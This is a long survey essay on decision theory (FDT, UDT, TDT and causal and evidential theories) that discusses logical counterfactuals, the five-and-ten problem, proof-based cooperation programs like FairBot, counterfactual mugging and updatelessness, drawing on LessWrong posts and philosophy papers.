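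A participant in the forum discussion *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* proposed a gene that is correlated with the decision to smoke, not just the desire, and argued that anyone who takes one box should then refrain from smoking. Suppose half the population has this gene, which is fatal and affects which algorithm a person's brain runs. The algorithm outputs "smoke" in 90% of carriers and 10% of everyone else. For an agent who doesn't know which algorithm she runs, the two formulas lead to different choices. If she conditions on the output being "smoke", her chance of having the gene rises from 50% to 90%, so she refrains. If she uses surgery to set the output to "smoke", the chance stays at 50%, so she smokes.

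But the difference disappears if she can read her own code. She then already knows which algorithm she has, whether or not the gene gave it to her, so working out its output tells her nothing more about the gene. This is the tickle defence again, with source code in place of a craving. Dai's algorithm has access to its own source code, so this case does not distinguish his version from Yudkowsky's.

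A better example is a variant of XOR blackmail in which a designer builds the agent after the letter has arrived and puts its contents into her prior. She knows her own code, and she has no observation to set aside, because she has been certain from the start that either she pays or the house has termites, but not both. If she conditions on "my algorithm outputs *pay*", the probability of termites falls to zero, so she pays $100 to avoid losing $10,000. Under surgery, the probability of termites is the same for either output, so she keeps the $100. Someone who favours conditioning could reply that the designer gave her the wrong prior, and that she should reason from one that does not include the letter. But then conditioning leads to good decisions only if somebody has chosen a suitable prior, much as surgery does only if somebody has drawn the right graph.

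## When are two processes the same computation?

All of these theories link an agent's choice to whatever reasons as she does, but none defines when two things reason alike. Hofstadter's players must rely on the others being the same kind of reasoner. Drescher stipulated that both players find the correct solution, which links their choices only if they are solving the same problem. In timeless decision theory (TDT), someone has to decide whether two players share one node or have one each. In functional decision theory (FDT), the node stands for the function that the agent computes, so she has to know which function that is and what else computes it.

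In updateless decision theory (UDT), whether two processes count as the same computation depends on the mathematical intuition and on whoever writes the world program. Dai's program for Newcomb's problem calls the agent's code, S, once for the forecast and once for the choice. One of his readers pointed out that another program fits the physical facts equally well. In that program, the forecast comes from a constant, S1, which stays the same when we ask what would happen if S returned something else. If S1 is in fact identical to S, the two programs give the same result for S's actual output and differ only for the outputs S could have returned instead. Under the second program, the agent takes both boxes. The reader agreed that Dai's program was the right one but thought somebody still had to explain why.

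### Calculators and symbols

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact of the matter about whether two processes are the same computation. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that works the same way, except that it shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. If the minus sign also marks negative numbers there, the foreign calculator does each sum and then reverses the sign of the answer, so the two machines run different algorithms. If people there use it to mark positive numbers, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

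MacAskill thinks that only our choice of how to read the symbols settles which description of a process is correct. He says the same of an agent and a predictor's simulation of her. If so, FDT recommends that she take one box under one reading and two boxes under another.

The calculators don't quite establish this, because under either reading, anyone who knows the rule can work out one display from the other. Suppose a simulation of the agent prints "both" whenever she would take one box, and "one" whenever she would take both. If the predictor knows about this reversal, the forecast still varies with the agent's output, and she should take one box whether or not we call the simulation the same algorithm. FDT needs one process's output to depend on the other's, which can happen even when the two processes aren't the same computation.

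MacAskill's other argument is harder to answer. On most accounts of physical computation, a system runs a program if its states can be matched to the program's states. There are many ways to match them, so very many systems count as running very many programs. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. If it did, she would have to suppose a different economy when she supposed that her algorithm gave a different output, and this could change which choice looks best.

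Demski, replying to MacAskill, agreed that a good account must not have this result, and called it one of the main obstacles to finding one. But he thinks we need some account of which computations are taking place for other reasons too, such as to say whether an organism is suffering. He also suggested that these dependencies may be subjective, as a Bayesian's probabilities are, rather than facts the agent has to discover. That makes the theory usable, but two agents who follow it could disagree about what depends on what without either being mistaken. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay from June 2026, still used the calculators as an argument against the theory.

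### Predictors who know very little

FDT recommends taking both boxes when the predictor looks only at eye colour. MacAskill argues that it must do the same when the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. He thinks most realistic predictors are like this, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem meant to motivate it.

MacAskill adds that there is no sharp line between a mere correlation and a prediction. We could start with a brain lesion that happens to correlate with full boxes and gradually make it more complicated until it amounts to a predictor studying the agent. At some point FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could change the recommendation.

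Demski answered that every theory based on expected utility has such switches, because a tiny change can always reverse the ranking of two nearly equal acts. He also thought that the dependence could be partial. Perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it disposes them to take both boxes. If a Scot who had read it supposed that she took one box, she might also suppose that the other readers did, which would slightly change what a predictor expects of Scots.

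With Newcomb's payoffs, taking one box is better if it raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points, since $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000. If dependence comes in degrees, FDT's advice changes at the point where the two choices have equal expected utility, as it does in other theories. But the agent then needs a number for the degree of dependence, and neither FDT nor Demski's reply gives a way to calculate it.

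### Supposing that arithmetic is different

Even if everyone agreed on which processes compute the agent's function, the agent would still have to suppose that the function gives an output it does not give. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objected that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and raised two other worries.

One problem is that the agent may have to break the laws of probability. While she supposes that her function outputs something other than what it does, she presumably stays certain of the basic facts of arithmetic. But those facts may entail that the supposition is false. She would then be certain of some premises while rejecting something that follows from them, so it is unclear what her expected utilities would mean.

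The other question is whether the agent should hold the function's outputs for all other problems fixed when she supposes a different output for the problem in front of her. If she doesn't, FDT may sometimes recommend an act in this problem because supposing it also changes the function's output in another, where a different act would be useful.

MacAskill tried such a supposition with an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, imagining that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so he ended up imagining a universe with no atoms and nothing of value. But an FDT agent is supposed to imagine our universe with a different forecast.

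Kocurek argued in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most agents need not suppose anything impossible. "If the president were taller" could be about the current president or about somebody else holding the office, and "if my algorithm chose one box" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the function the agent actually computes has a different output, which is impossible, or that she computes a different function, which is possible. People rarely know which function describes their own deliberation, so Kocurek thinks the second reading suits them better. Only an agent who is certain which function she computes, and would stay certain whatever its output, needs the first reading. An AI that can read its own source code might be such an agent.

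Kocurek, a causal theorist, accepts FDT's verdicts only for the sake of argument, and says the second reading still gives them in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. Kocurek doesn't list the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the second reading has the same trouble with a causally unconnected twin as Schwarz's similar suggestion does.

Kocurek proposes that agents who know their own function reinterpret their words. To suppose that the function outputs "one box", the agent considers readings of the symbols on which that sentence is true, then asks what else is true on those readings. The theorist who describes the agent keeps the usual meanings, so the agent's beliefs can obey the laws of probability as the theorist states them. This deals with Schwarz's worry about probability. The proposal leaves open which readings are reasonable, and that determines whether the forecast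 changes along with the output.

Demski argued that causal decision theory (CDT) can't avoid the difficulty either. If the physical world is a mathematical structure, then asking what would happen if my hand moved differently also means supposing that some mathematics is different. Another reader objected that we can ask what a physical system would do if its state suddenly changed, without changing any mathematics. That seems right, and it gives CDT an advantage over FDT, since nobody knows how to change a function's output without changing its definition.

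### Near-copies

Two real players are unlikely to compute exactly the same function. Soares and Levinstein say that an FDT agent cooperates with a twin running "(a close approximation of) my algorithm". In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, Sylvester Kollin (2022) argued that the agent would defect.

Nobody can carry out FDT or UDT perfectly, so each player approximates the ideal theory with whatever shortcuts and computing time she has. Kollin draws a graph with arrows from the ideal theory to each player's approximation, and from each approximation to that player's act. If one player sets the node for her own approximation, surgery cuts the arrow from the ideal theory to that node, so the other player's act does not change.

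In TDT's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. If a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p* whatever she does, cooperating is worth 5*p* to her and defecting is worth 6*p* + (1 − *p*) = 5*p* + 1. So she defects, as a CDT agent would.

A player who conditions on her output instead of using surgery may cooperate. Her output is evidence of what the ideal theory recommends, and therefore of what the other player's approximation will recommend. If the two match with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 5*q* and defecting is worth 6 − 5*q*, so she cooperates when *q* is above 60%. Conditioning and surgery lead to different choices here, although neither player has observed anything that the other has not. Kollin prefers conditioning for this reason, but notes that many people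 think another problem, Troll Bridge, is a reason to prefer surgery.

Kollin considers several ways to save cooperation under surgery:

- **The players might happen to use the same approximation.** With these payoffs, a player should cooperate if she thinks this is more than 20% likely. Kollin thinks there are far too many ways to approximate a theory for the chance to be that high.
- **They might both use some obvious standard approximation.** They would have to match in every detail, and the player with more computing power would have to leave some of it unused.
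- **Each might imagine that she is running the ideal theory.** Kollin argues that each would then expect the other to cooperate, see a chance to exploit her, and defect.

The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is only a good psychologist. If the predictor models the agent's own approximation, the forecast depends on that approximation, and the agent takes one box.

One reader thought Kollin took the rules for logical nodes too seriously. People add these nodes to get a practical model of what happens when they decide, so an agent may use one node for two similar programs if that model works well. This would restore cooperation, but the agent would need a standard for when a model works well. She cannot test the model by choosing differently and seeing what happens, because she chooses only once.

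Kollin's argument concerns players who calculate differently, but a related problem arises under FDT's published formula when players calculate the same way and observe different things. The node in that formula represents the agent's output given her own observation. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, one a guard and the other an inmate. When the guard supposes that FDT recommends cooperating, she supposes it only for agents who have observed what she has, which excludes the inmate.

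Choosing a whole policy fixes this for ideal players, because the policy node covers both roles. If the agent treats the two roles as equally likely, cooperating in both is worth 5, defecting in both is worth 1, and cooperating in only one is worth 3 on average. So she chooses to cooperate in both, provided she judges the policy as if she did not yet know her role. A guard who cared only about guards would prefer the policy where guards defect and inmates cooperate. Kollin accepts the fix for ideal players, but it doesn't help players who approximate the theory in different ways, since each then has her own policy node.

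### Proofs in place of counterfactuals

An agent might be able to avoid the question of sameness by searching for proofs of what each policy leads to. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes this method, which is known as proof-based UDT. The world program may contain copies of the agent written in another programming language or in deliberately scrambled code. Someone drawing a graph would have to recognise each copy. A proof also has to account for the copies, but finding it is a matter of general mathematics, and nobody has to decide beforehand what counts as a copy.

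The method still handles false premises badly, because "if I take this act, that outcome follows" counts as true whenever the agent does not take the act.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent who wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses this choice to show how proof-based reasoning can fail.

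The agent knows her own source code and the universe's, and the universe pays out whatever she takes. She spends a long time looking for a proof of how much each bill would give her, which may be $0, $5 or $10. If she finds a proof in which the $5 bill gives more, she takes it. Otherwise she takes the $10 bill.

It seems she should end up with $10, since no valid proof could show that the $5 bill is the better choice. But let S be the statement "if I take the $5 bill, I get $5, and if I take the $10 bill, I get $0".

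1. Suppose that there is a proof of S.
2. If she searches for long enough, she finds a proof that favours the $5 bill, and takes that bill.
3. She then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. She does not take the $10 bill, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can follow steps 1 to 3 herself, which means that this conditional is also provable.
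5. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, whenever a system of arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.
6. So S is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes $5.

*Embedded Agency* calls this a *spurious proof*. The agent rejects the $10 bill because she can prove that taking it would give her nothing, but this is "true" only because she rejects it. Thinking for longer makes the problem worse, because the argument applies once she has searched far enough.

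If she instead searches proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first that shows what both bills give her, she takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too. Replacing the universe with a more complicated program that does the same thing makes the genuine proof longer but hardly changes the length of the spurious one.

The standard patch has the agent first look for a proof that she will not take some act. If she finds one, she immediately takes that act. This would make the proof's conclusion false, so a sound system contains no such proof. The patch also blocks step 2. To show that a proof of S would make her take the $5 bill, she would first have to show that she will not find a proof that she rejects the $10 bill. That amounts to proving that her own system is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says the system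 cannot do if it is consistent.

Proof-based UDT's search through outcomes from best to worst has a similar effect. If the agent could prove that she won't adopt some policy, she could also prove that adopting it leads to the best outcome on her list. She would then adopt it, contradicting the first proof. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* credits this argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

Agents who use probabilities have a version of the problem. An agent who is certain that she will take the $10 bill cannot condition on taking the $5 bill, because that would mean dividing by zero. Some uncertainty about the world doesn't help much, because if she is 95% sure that she faces the five-and-ten problem, she can still reason spuriously about the cases in that 95%. *Embedded Agency* therefore considers an agent who takes a different action whenever she is too sure what she will do. She tries every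 action occasionally, so she can learn what each one leads to.

But what she learns may mislead her. Suppose such an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. If she steals only as a rare, unpredictable experiment, the interviewer may not foresee it or may not mind, so the experiment goes well. If she normally stole, nobody would hire her. The experiment shows what happens when she acts unexpectedly, but she needs to know what would happen if she normally acted that way.

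People easily choose $10 over $5. A person who is asked what would happen if she took the $5 might say that she would have to be blind. This is an odd prediction about herself, but it doesn't stop her from taking the $10. Nobody has formalized how she does this.

### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose that two people each submit a program to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and that each program can read the other's source code. A simple way to cooperate is to write a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate, and nobody can exploit them. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this approach is fragile, because adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs.

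*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), whose six authors include Patrick LaVictoire, Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky, describes a program called FairBot that looks at behaviour instead. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

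If two copies of FairBot each tried to simulate the other, the simulations would go on forever. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a short argument that they cooperate if they search for proofs instead. If there is a proof of "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", each copy will find it and cooperate. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and this conditional is itself provable. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

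The two programs can be written in different languages and even use different formal systems. FairBot's one weakness is that it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, when it could safely defect. PrudentBot, which is more selective, defects against such a program.

| | Plays against itself | Against FairBot | Against a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies-only program | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
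| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that two FairBots still cooperate if their length limit is high enough. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes other programs that do the same. One of them cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's, which is close to how Hofstadter's players reason. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer.

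These results show that cooperation doesn't require the players to be the same computation, or to decide whether they are. But they don't show that FDT is right. FairBot cooperates because its programmer wrote it to do so under certain conditions, not because it calculates that cooperating is best for it. Both people submitting FairBot is also a Nash equilibrium of the game in which people choose programs. A causal theorist can recommend submitting FairBot, because the program she submits causally affects what the other program does. The proofs also require each player to see the other's source code, which two prisoners in separate cells cannot do.

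### When computing power hurts

Proofs don't remove every difficulty with predictors. In 2010 Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem that Vladimir Slepnev, a LessWrong contributor, published in 2011 as "agent simulates predictor". The agent has far more computing power than the predictor, enough to run its entire calculation before she chooses. She then knows what is in the opaque box, and she takes both boxes. The predictor is too slow to simulate her, but it can work out by general reasoning that she will take both, so it leaves the opaque box empty. A less powerful agent might have taken only the opaque box and found the million.

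*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* gives one formal case in which proof-based UDT succeeds and one in which it fails. Both cases use Peano arithmetic, a system of axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms for set theory. ZFC is stronger, and can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about the agent's choice is true.

In the successful case, the predictor searches through every proof in Peano arithmetic, and the agent searches through ZFC proofs up to some large length. The agent can prove that she takes one box if and only if the predictor can prove that she does. So she can prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. She can't prove that taking both leads to $1,001,000, so she takes one box, and the predictor fills it.

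In the other case, the agent and predictor swap systems, so the predictor has the stronger axioms but a limited search, and the agent has the weaker axioms and no search limit.

- If the predictor fills the box, the agent can verify this by following the predictor's search to its end. She proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and takes both.
- If the predictor leaves it empty, she can verify that too. She proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and takes both.

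The predictor can prove that she takes both boxes either way, so it leaves the opaque box empty and she gets $1,000.

One reader commented on the post that the agent in the second case cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. Perhaps she is right to take both boxes when she has no reason to trust the forecast. The reader was still worried, because the agent proves that taking one box would give her nothing and never proves that it would give her a million, although an agent who took one box would have got the million.

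An agent might do better to choose early, using only a small part of her computing power, so that the predictor can follow her reasoning. She would then ignore facts she could have worked out. Under UDT, an agent already chooses without relying on what she has observed, and this would extend the idea to the results of her own calculations. *Embedded Agency* lists how to do this as an open problem in decision theory.

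### Logical induction and after

Many of these examples involve agents who either know every mathematical fact or act only on what they can prove. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a method for agents between these extremes. A *logical inductor* is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it has more time to calculate. Its probabilities must be good enough that, if they are used as market prices, no efficient betting strategy that risks only a limited amount of money can make an unlimited profit.

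This supplies much of the theory of logical uncertainty that Dai's mathematical intuition had lacked. Demski offered it as a substantial reply to the complaint that FDT's probabilities cannot exist. An agent with such beliefs doesn't have to be certain of everything that follows from what she knows. Before she has worked out her own output, she can give each possible output some probability and ask what she would expect if she learned that it was hers.

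But that is conditioning, and in the same exchange Demski wrote that logical induction had so far given only "a kind of 'logically uncertain evidential conditional'", which is closer in spirit to evidential decision theory and behaves like FDT in some problems but not in general. He considered the lack of a theory of logical counterfactuals so serious that it would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it.

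Demski finds the proof-based theories more encouraging, as toy models. In modal UDT, for example, the agent counts an act as possible when she cannot prove that she won't take it. This gives her well-defined alternatives to compare, even though she is a deterministic program that can take only one of them.

The products 123 × 456 and 124 × 456, which caused trouble for TDT's graphs, also show the limits of logical induction. A logical inductor can determine that the second product is 456 more than the first without calculating either. Conditional on the first being 57,000, it should then estimate the second as 57,456. Once it has calculated both, that condition has a probability close to zero, and the method no longer guarantees a sensible estimate.

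## Should a decision-maker set aside what it has learned?

In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay after tails. An agent who follows timeless decision theory (TDT) takes the result of the toss into account when she chooses. An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) carries out the plan she would have chosen before the toss, so she pays the $100 after tails even though she gets nothing in return. Most philosophers think that a person should use everything she knows when she chooses, so anyone who is not already a UDT agent needs a reason to set some of that knowledge aside.

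### Reasons to act on an old plan

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), Julian Stastny finds four considerations that could move such a person, and they justify different behaviour.

One reason to set aside what one has learned is the value of commitment. An agent who binds herself to pay before the toss gains $4,950 on average. She can't foresee every problem of this sort, so she makes one general commitment. In each later problem, she will do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do when she made it, had she known about the problem. If she followed theory X until then, the theory she follows afterward is known as "Son of X".

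What she commits to depends on the theory she started with. The LessWrong Wiki works out when followers of causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) would agree to pay in counterfactual mugging, if Omega makes its prediction from a scan of the agent:

| When she can commit | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Agrees to pay | Agrees to pay |
| After the scan, before she learns how the coin landed | Refuses | Agrees to pay |
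| After she learns that it landed tails | Refuses | Refuses |

The CDT agent thinks her commitment can affect the prediction only if she makes it before the scan. The EDT agent treats her commitment as evidence about the prediction whether she makes it before or after the scan, as long as she thinks the commitment and the prediction are correlated.

Suppose an agent makes her general commitment on Monday. On Friday, Omega asks her for $100 based on a prediction it made on Sunday. Son of CDT refuses and Son of EDT pays. If Omega had asked before Monday, neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent would have had a reason to pay.

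Son of CDT also weakens the argument from stability under self-modification. A designer has good reason to want an AI that will not rewrite its own decision procedure, since rewriting is risky and may discard the designer's work. But as Yudkowsky's reply to Drescher implied, Son of CDT has no reason to rewrite itself either, and it still refuses when the prediction is old. Stability is therefore a reason to reject plain CDT and EDT, but not a reason to prefer UDT to Son of CDT.

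An agent might instead care about what happens in the world where the coin landed heads. If she gives that world *w* times the weight of her own, she pays when 10,000*w* is more than 100, so *w* only has to be above 1%. If Omega offered only $101, *w* would have to be above 99%. This reason for paying applies even if she never had a chance to commit, but it doesn't apply to an orthodox CDT agent, who thinks that paying causes nothing in the other world.

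It also raises the question of whether the other world exists. In the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai pointed out that his first post on UDT had explicitly stated its metaphysical assumptions. Someone who believes, like Tegmark, that all mathematical structures exist can care about the agent who saw heads as a real person, while anyone else has to care about people who are only hypothetical.

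Another possibility is that Omega predicts the agent's choice by simulating her. If she is the simulation, paying costs no real money and wins the real agent $10,000. If she cares about the real agent's money and has probability *s* of being the simulation, she pays when 10,000*s* is more than 100(1 − *s*), or when *s* is above about 1%. Even a CDT agent can reason this way.

Stastny calls this simple and elegant at first sight but "pretty hairy" in detail:

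- Omega was supposed to be honest, and a simulated Omega that reports a real coin toss is not.
- A cheap simulation of a very complex agent may not choose as the agent would.
- Omega could simulate someone who reasons as she does but wants something else. If she wants paperclips and the simulated agent wants staples, neither has a reason to help the other. This is mainly a problem for CDT agents.
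- Some combinations of a decision theory with a rule for estimating who and where one is allow a bookmaker to offer bets that guarantee the agent a loss.

Such losses suggest a last reason not to update, which is that all the theories that do update look worse. Stastny thinks the case for UDT gets most of its strength from those theories' reliance on anthropic reasoning.

Dai had moved away from anthropic probabilities because of a case like this. He described it in a 2007 message that he reposted in *UDT2 and Against UD+ASSA* (2019). A mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and throws a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. You then guess whether it landed on 0, and he supports your family if you are right. All the copies give the same answer.

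If you regard yourself as a random sample from all your copies across the ten possible throws, you would give 0 a probability of 91%, because 91 of the 100 copies are in the world where the die shows 0. But guessing 0 helps your family in only one throw out of ten, while guessing "not 0" helps them in nine. Dai would guess "not 0", and concluded that he should weigh the outcomes he cares about without asking which copy he probably is. A reader replied that 91% might still be the correct prediction of what you will see, even though it is the wrong number to bet with, which doesn't contradict Dai's advice.

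### Plans and binding in philosophy

Philosophers had argued for keeping to earlier plans long before Dai. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier defended *constrained maximisation*. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate too, even when she could gain by exploiting them. Gauthier held that if it is rational to acquire this disposition, it is rational to act on it.

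His argument depends on people being able to read each other's dispositions better than chance. Take the payoffs from Dai's AI-submission case: 5 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 6 and 0 if only one player defects. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate 80% of the time, and otherwise both defect. An ordinary maximiser fools a constrained one 20% of the time. On average, a constrained maximiser gets

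½ × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1) + ½ × (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1) = 2.5

and an ordinary one gets ½ × (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1) + ½ × 1 = 1.5. If people could not tell the two types apart at all, the ordinary maximiser would do better.

Gauthier later proposed a stricter test in "Assure and Threaten" (1994), under which an agent should continue with a plan only if she expects to do better than if she had never adopted it. By this test, the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker should pay the driver, since without the plan she would be dead. But someone who meets Omega after tails should keep her $100, because paying would leave her worse off than if she had never adopted the plan.

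Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice*, from *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), is more permissive. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and follows it even when she would otherwise prefer to abandon it. She pays Omega if she had resolved to pay, but under this theory she has no reason to follow a plan she never made.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne drew a different lesson in "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" (2004). In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She may stay in the garden only if she eats finitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, eating one more never changes whether the total is finite or infinite, so she should eat each piece. She eats them all and has to leave the garden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne thought that Eve needs a way to bind herself,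 and that her disaster doesn't count against the theory she followed.

Christopher Meacham replied in "Binding and Its Consequences" (2010) that this defence would also excuse a CDT agent for leaving Newcomb's problem without the million, since she would have taken one box if she could have bound herself early enough. He suggested rejecting the defence and described *cohesive decision theory*, under which an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do, even if she never had the chance.

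Meacham's theory is therefore as updateless as Dai's, and it appeared in a philosophy journal only a year after Dai's first post. UDT is more distinctive in its account of what the plan controls. Dai's agent chooses the output of an algorithm, so her plan also covers copies and predictors that no act of binding could have causally affected. Dai and other contributors to LessWrong later considered whether an agent should set aside mathematical facts as well as observations.

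### A commitment to one's past self

The July 2026 essay that restated MacAskill's Bomb problem proposes to stop calling any of this decision theory. Under its proposal, ordinary decision theory covers which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" covers how one should force one's future self to be irrational. A person makes a single "great commitment" to act in whatever way it would have been good to precommit to. From then on she pays the driver, refuses the blackmailer and takes the box with the bomb. She may think that taking the bomb is a terrible choice, but she does it out of loyalty to her past self.

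The essay compares this with telling yourself in the evening to get up early, which can be enough to get you up in the morning even if you don't feel like it. Whether anyone could keep such a commitment with a live bomb in front of her is an empirical question.

This removes much of the quarrel with causal theorists, who already agree that binding oneself can be beneficial. But it shares the limits of Son of X. It gives no advice to someone who reads the predictor's note without ever having made the commitment. If she made it after the forecast, it may or may not cover her case, depending on whether she started from CDT or EDT. The essay answers that hardly anybody has faced a predictor accurate enough for this to matter. It prefers another framing, though, and holds that this one ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions.

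### The coin has already landed

Someone who refuses to pay Omega can accept all of this. She agrees that it would have been good to be bound to pay, but she is not bound, and the coin landed tails. If she pays, she loses $100 and nobody gains anything, even in a parallel world, because Nesov's coin is deterministic.

A defender of UDT replies that Omega's prediction depends on how the player reasons at this point. If she accepts the argument for refusing now, so would the agent whose choice Omega predicts after heads, and people who accept it can expect to win less, as judged before the coin is tossed. The critic answers that this expectation includes the heads case, which she knows didn't happen. As with Schwarz's blackmailer, the two sides agree about the payoffs but not about which cases to count.

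*Two Types of Updatelessness* separates commitments that only bring gains from commitments that help one possible self at the expense of another. Counterfactual mugging involves the second kind, because the self who sees tails exists whatever she would do, and paying leaves her $100 poorer. In "agent simulates predictor", an agent who would take one box never finds herself in the world where the box is empty, so no possible self loses by the commitment. Someone could take a position in between by accepting commitments like that one and still refusing to pay Omega.

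Economists face a similar choice when they study threats. In an example from the LessWrong Wiki, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once Bob has stolen something small, carrying out the threat only adds to her loss. Standard game theory therefore dismisses the threat, under a rule called *subgame perfection*, which requires each player's strategy to be rational from every point in the game onward. UDT drops this rule. Suppose Alice loses 10 from the theft and another 100 from taking revenge. If Bob always steals from people who let it go, but only 5% of the time from people who take revenge, a policy of revenge reduces her average loss from 10 to 0.05 × 110 = 5.5. If Bob does steal, however, the policy leaves Alice with a loss of 110 instead of 10, and Bob is beaten up.

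### How far back should the prior go?

Under UDT, an agent judges plans from her prior, but the theory doesn't specify how ignorant that prior should be. Nesov raised the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) by replacing the coin toss in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid in the even case.

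If you thought beforehand that the digit was equally likely to be odd or even, the calculation is the same as before. But no world exists in which that digit is odd. Stastny finds it "nonsensical" to care about an impossible world, so caring about other worlds is no reason to pay here.

It is also unclear what Omega is supposed to predict. When the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what you would do if it were even. Nesov imagined that Omega takes your program, replaces the part that checks the digit with the answer "even", and runs the rest. A reader wondered whether he would also pay if Omega asked because 0 is even, and how Omega would compute a case in which 0 was odd. The knowledge that 0 is even is spread throughout a mind, so there may be no single part to replace. Nesov thought making the change would be harder but still possible in principle.

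Dai suggested that an agent in this position might be unsure of her own code. If her calculation returns "even", the digit may be even, or Omega may have altered her program to return "even" regardless. She can then pay without believing that arithmetic could have been different. But this reason for paying depends on her uncertainty about whether she is being simulated, so it doesn't show that she should set aside a fact she is sure of.

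*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives a better argument for setting aside what a decision-maker has learned. An AI can't yet compute the millionth digit of pi, but it must write a program that will act for it later, with all the computing power the program needs. Deciding whether the program should pay if Omega asks amounts to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI considers the two equally likely, so it should accept. The program must therefore pay even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4, and the AI would have reason to rewrite a program that refused.

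One reader of that post thought the comparison with coins fails. Normally a UDT agent has a fixed collection of possible worlds, and she learns from her observations only where she is in it. From a mathematical fact, she can learn that some of those worlds were never possible, which changes how she values every plan. The reader concluded that UDT's assumptions no longer hold and that the agent should probably not pay. The AI and its designer would then get opposite advice, which is the kind of inconsistency UDT was meant to remove.

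Dai connected the puzzle to bargaining in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). Suppose you want only paperclips. Omega has computed the millionth digit of pi, found it odd, and given you control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, an agent who wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. That agent now asks you to hand over your universe. Before either of you knew the digit, you would both have agreed to swap, since a 50% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips is far better than a 50% chance of 10¹⁰. But you have now checked the digit yourself, so you know that handing over the universe gets you no paperclips.

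Two people who build an AI together face a more ordinary version of this problem. They can fix now how much weight the AI gives each person's values, or let it bargain on their behalf once it knows more. Weights they fix now may look wrong given facts the AI works out later. Dai did not know whether they should wait, or bargain as though they knew even less than they do.

An unchanging prior causes trouble with ordinary coins too. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines that Omega returns a week after the first mugging and asks for another $100 because of the *same* coin toss. The prior still gives heads and tails equal chances, so the UDT agent pays again. After a year of weekly visits, she has paid $5,200. The policy's expected value, calculated before the toss, is $257,400, and no later observation can make her stop paying.

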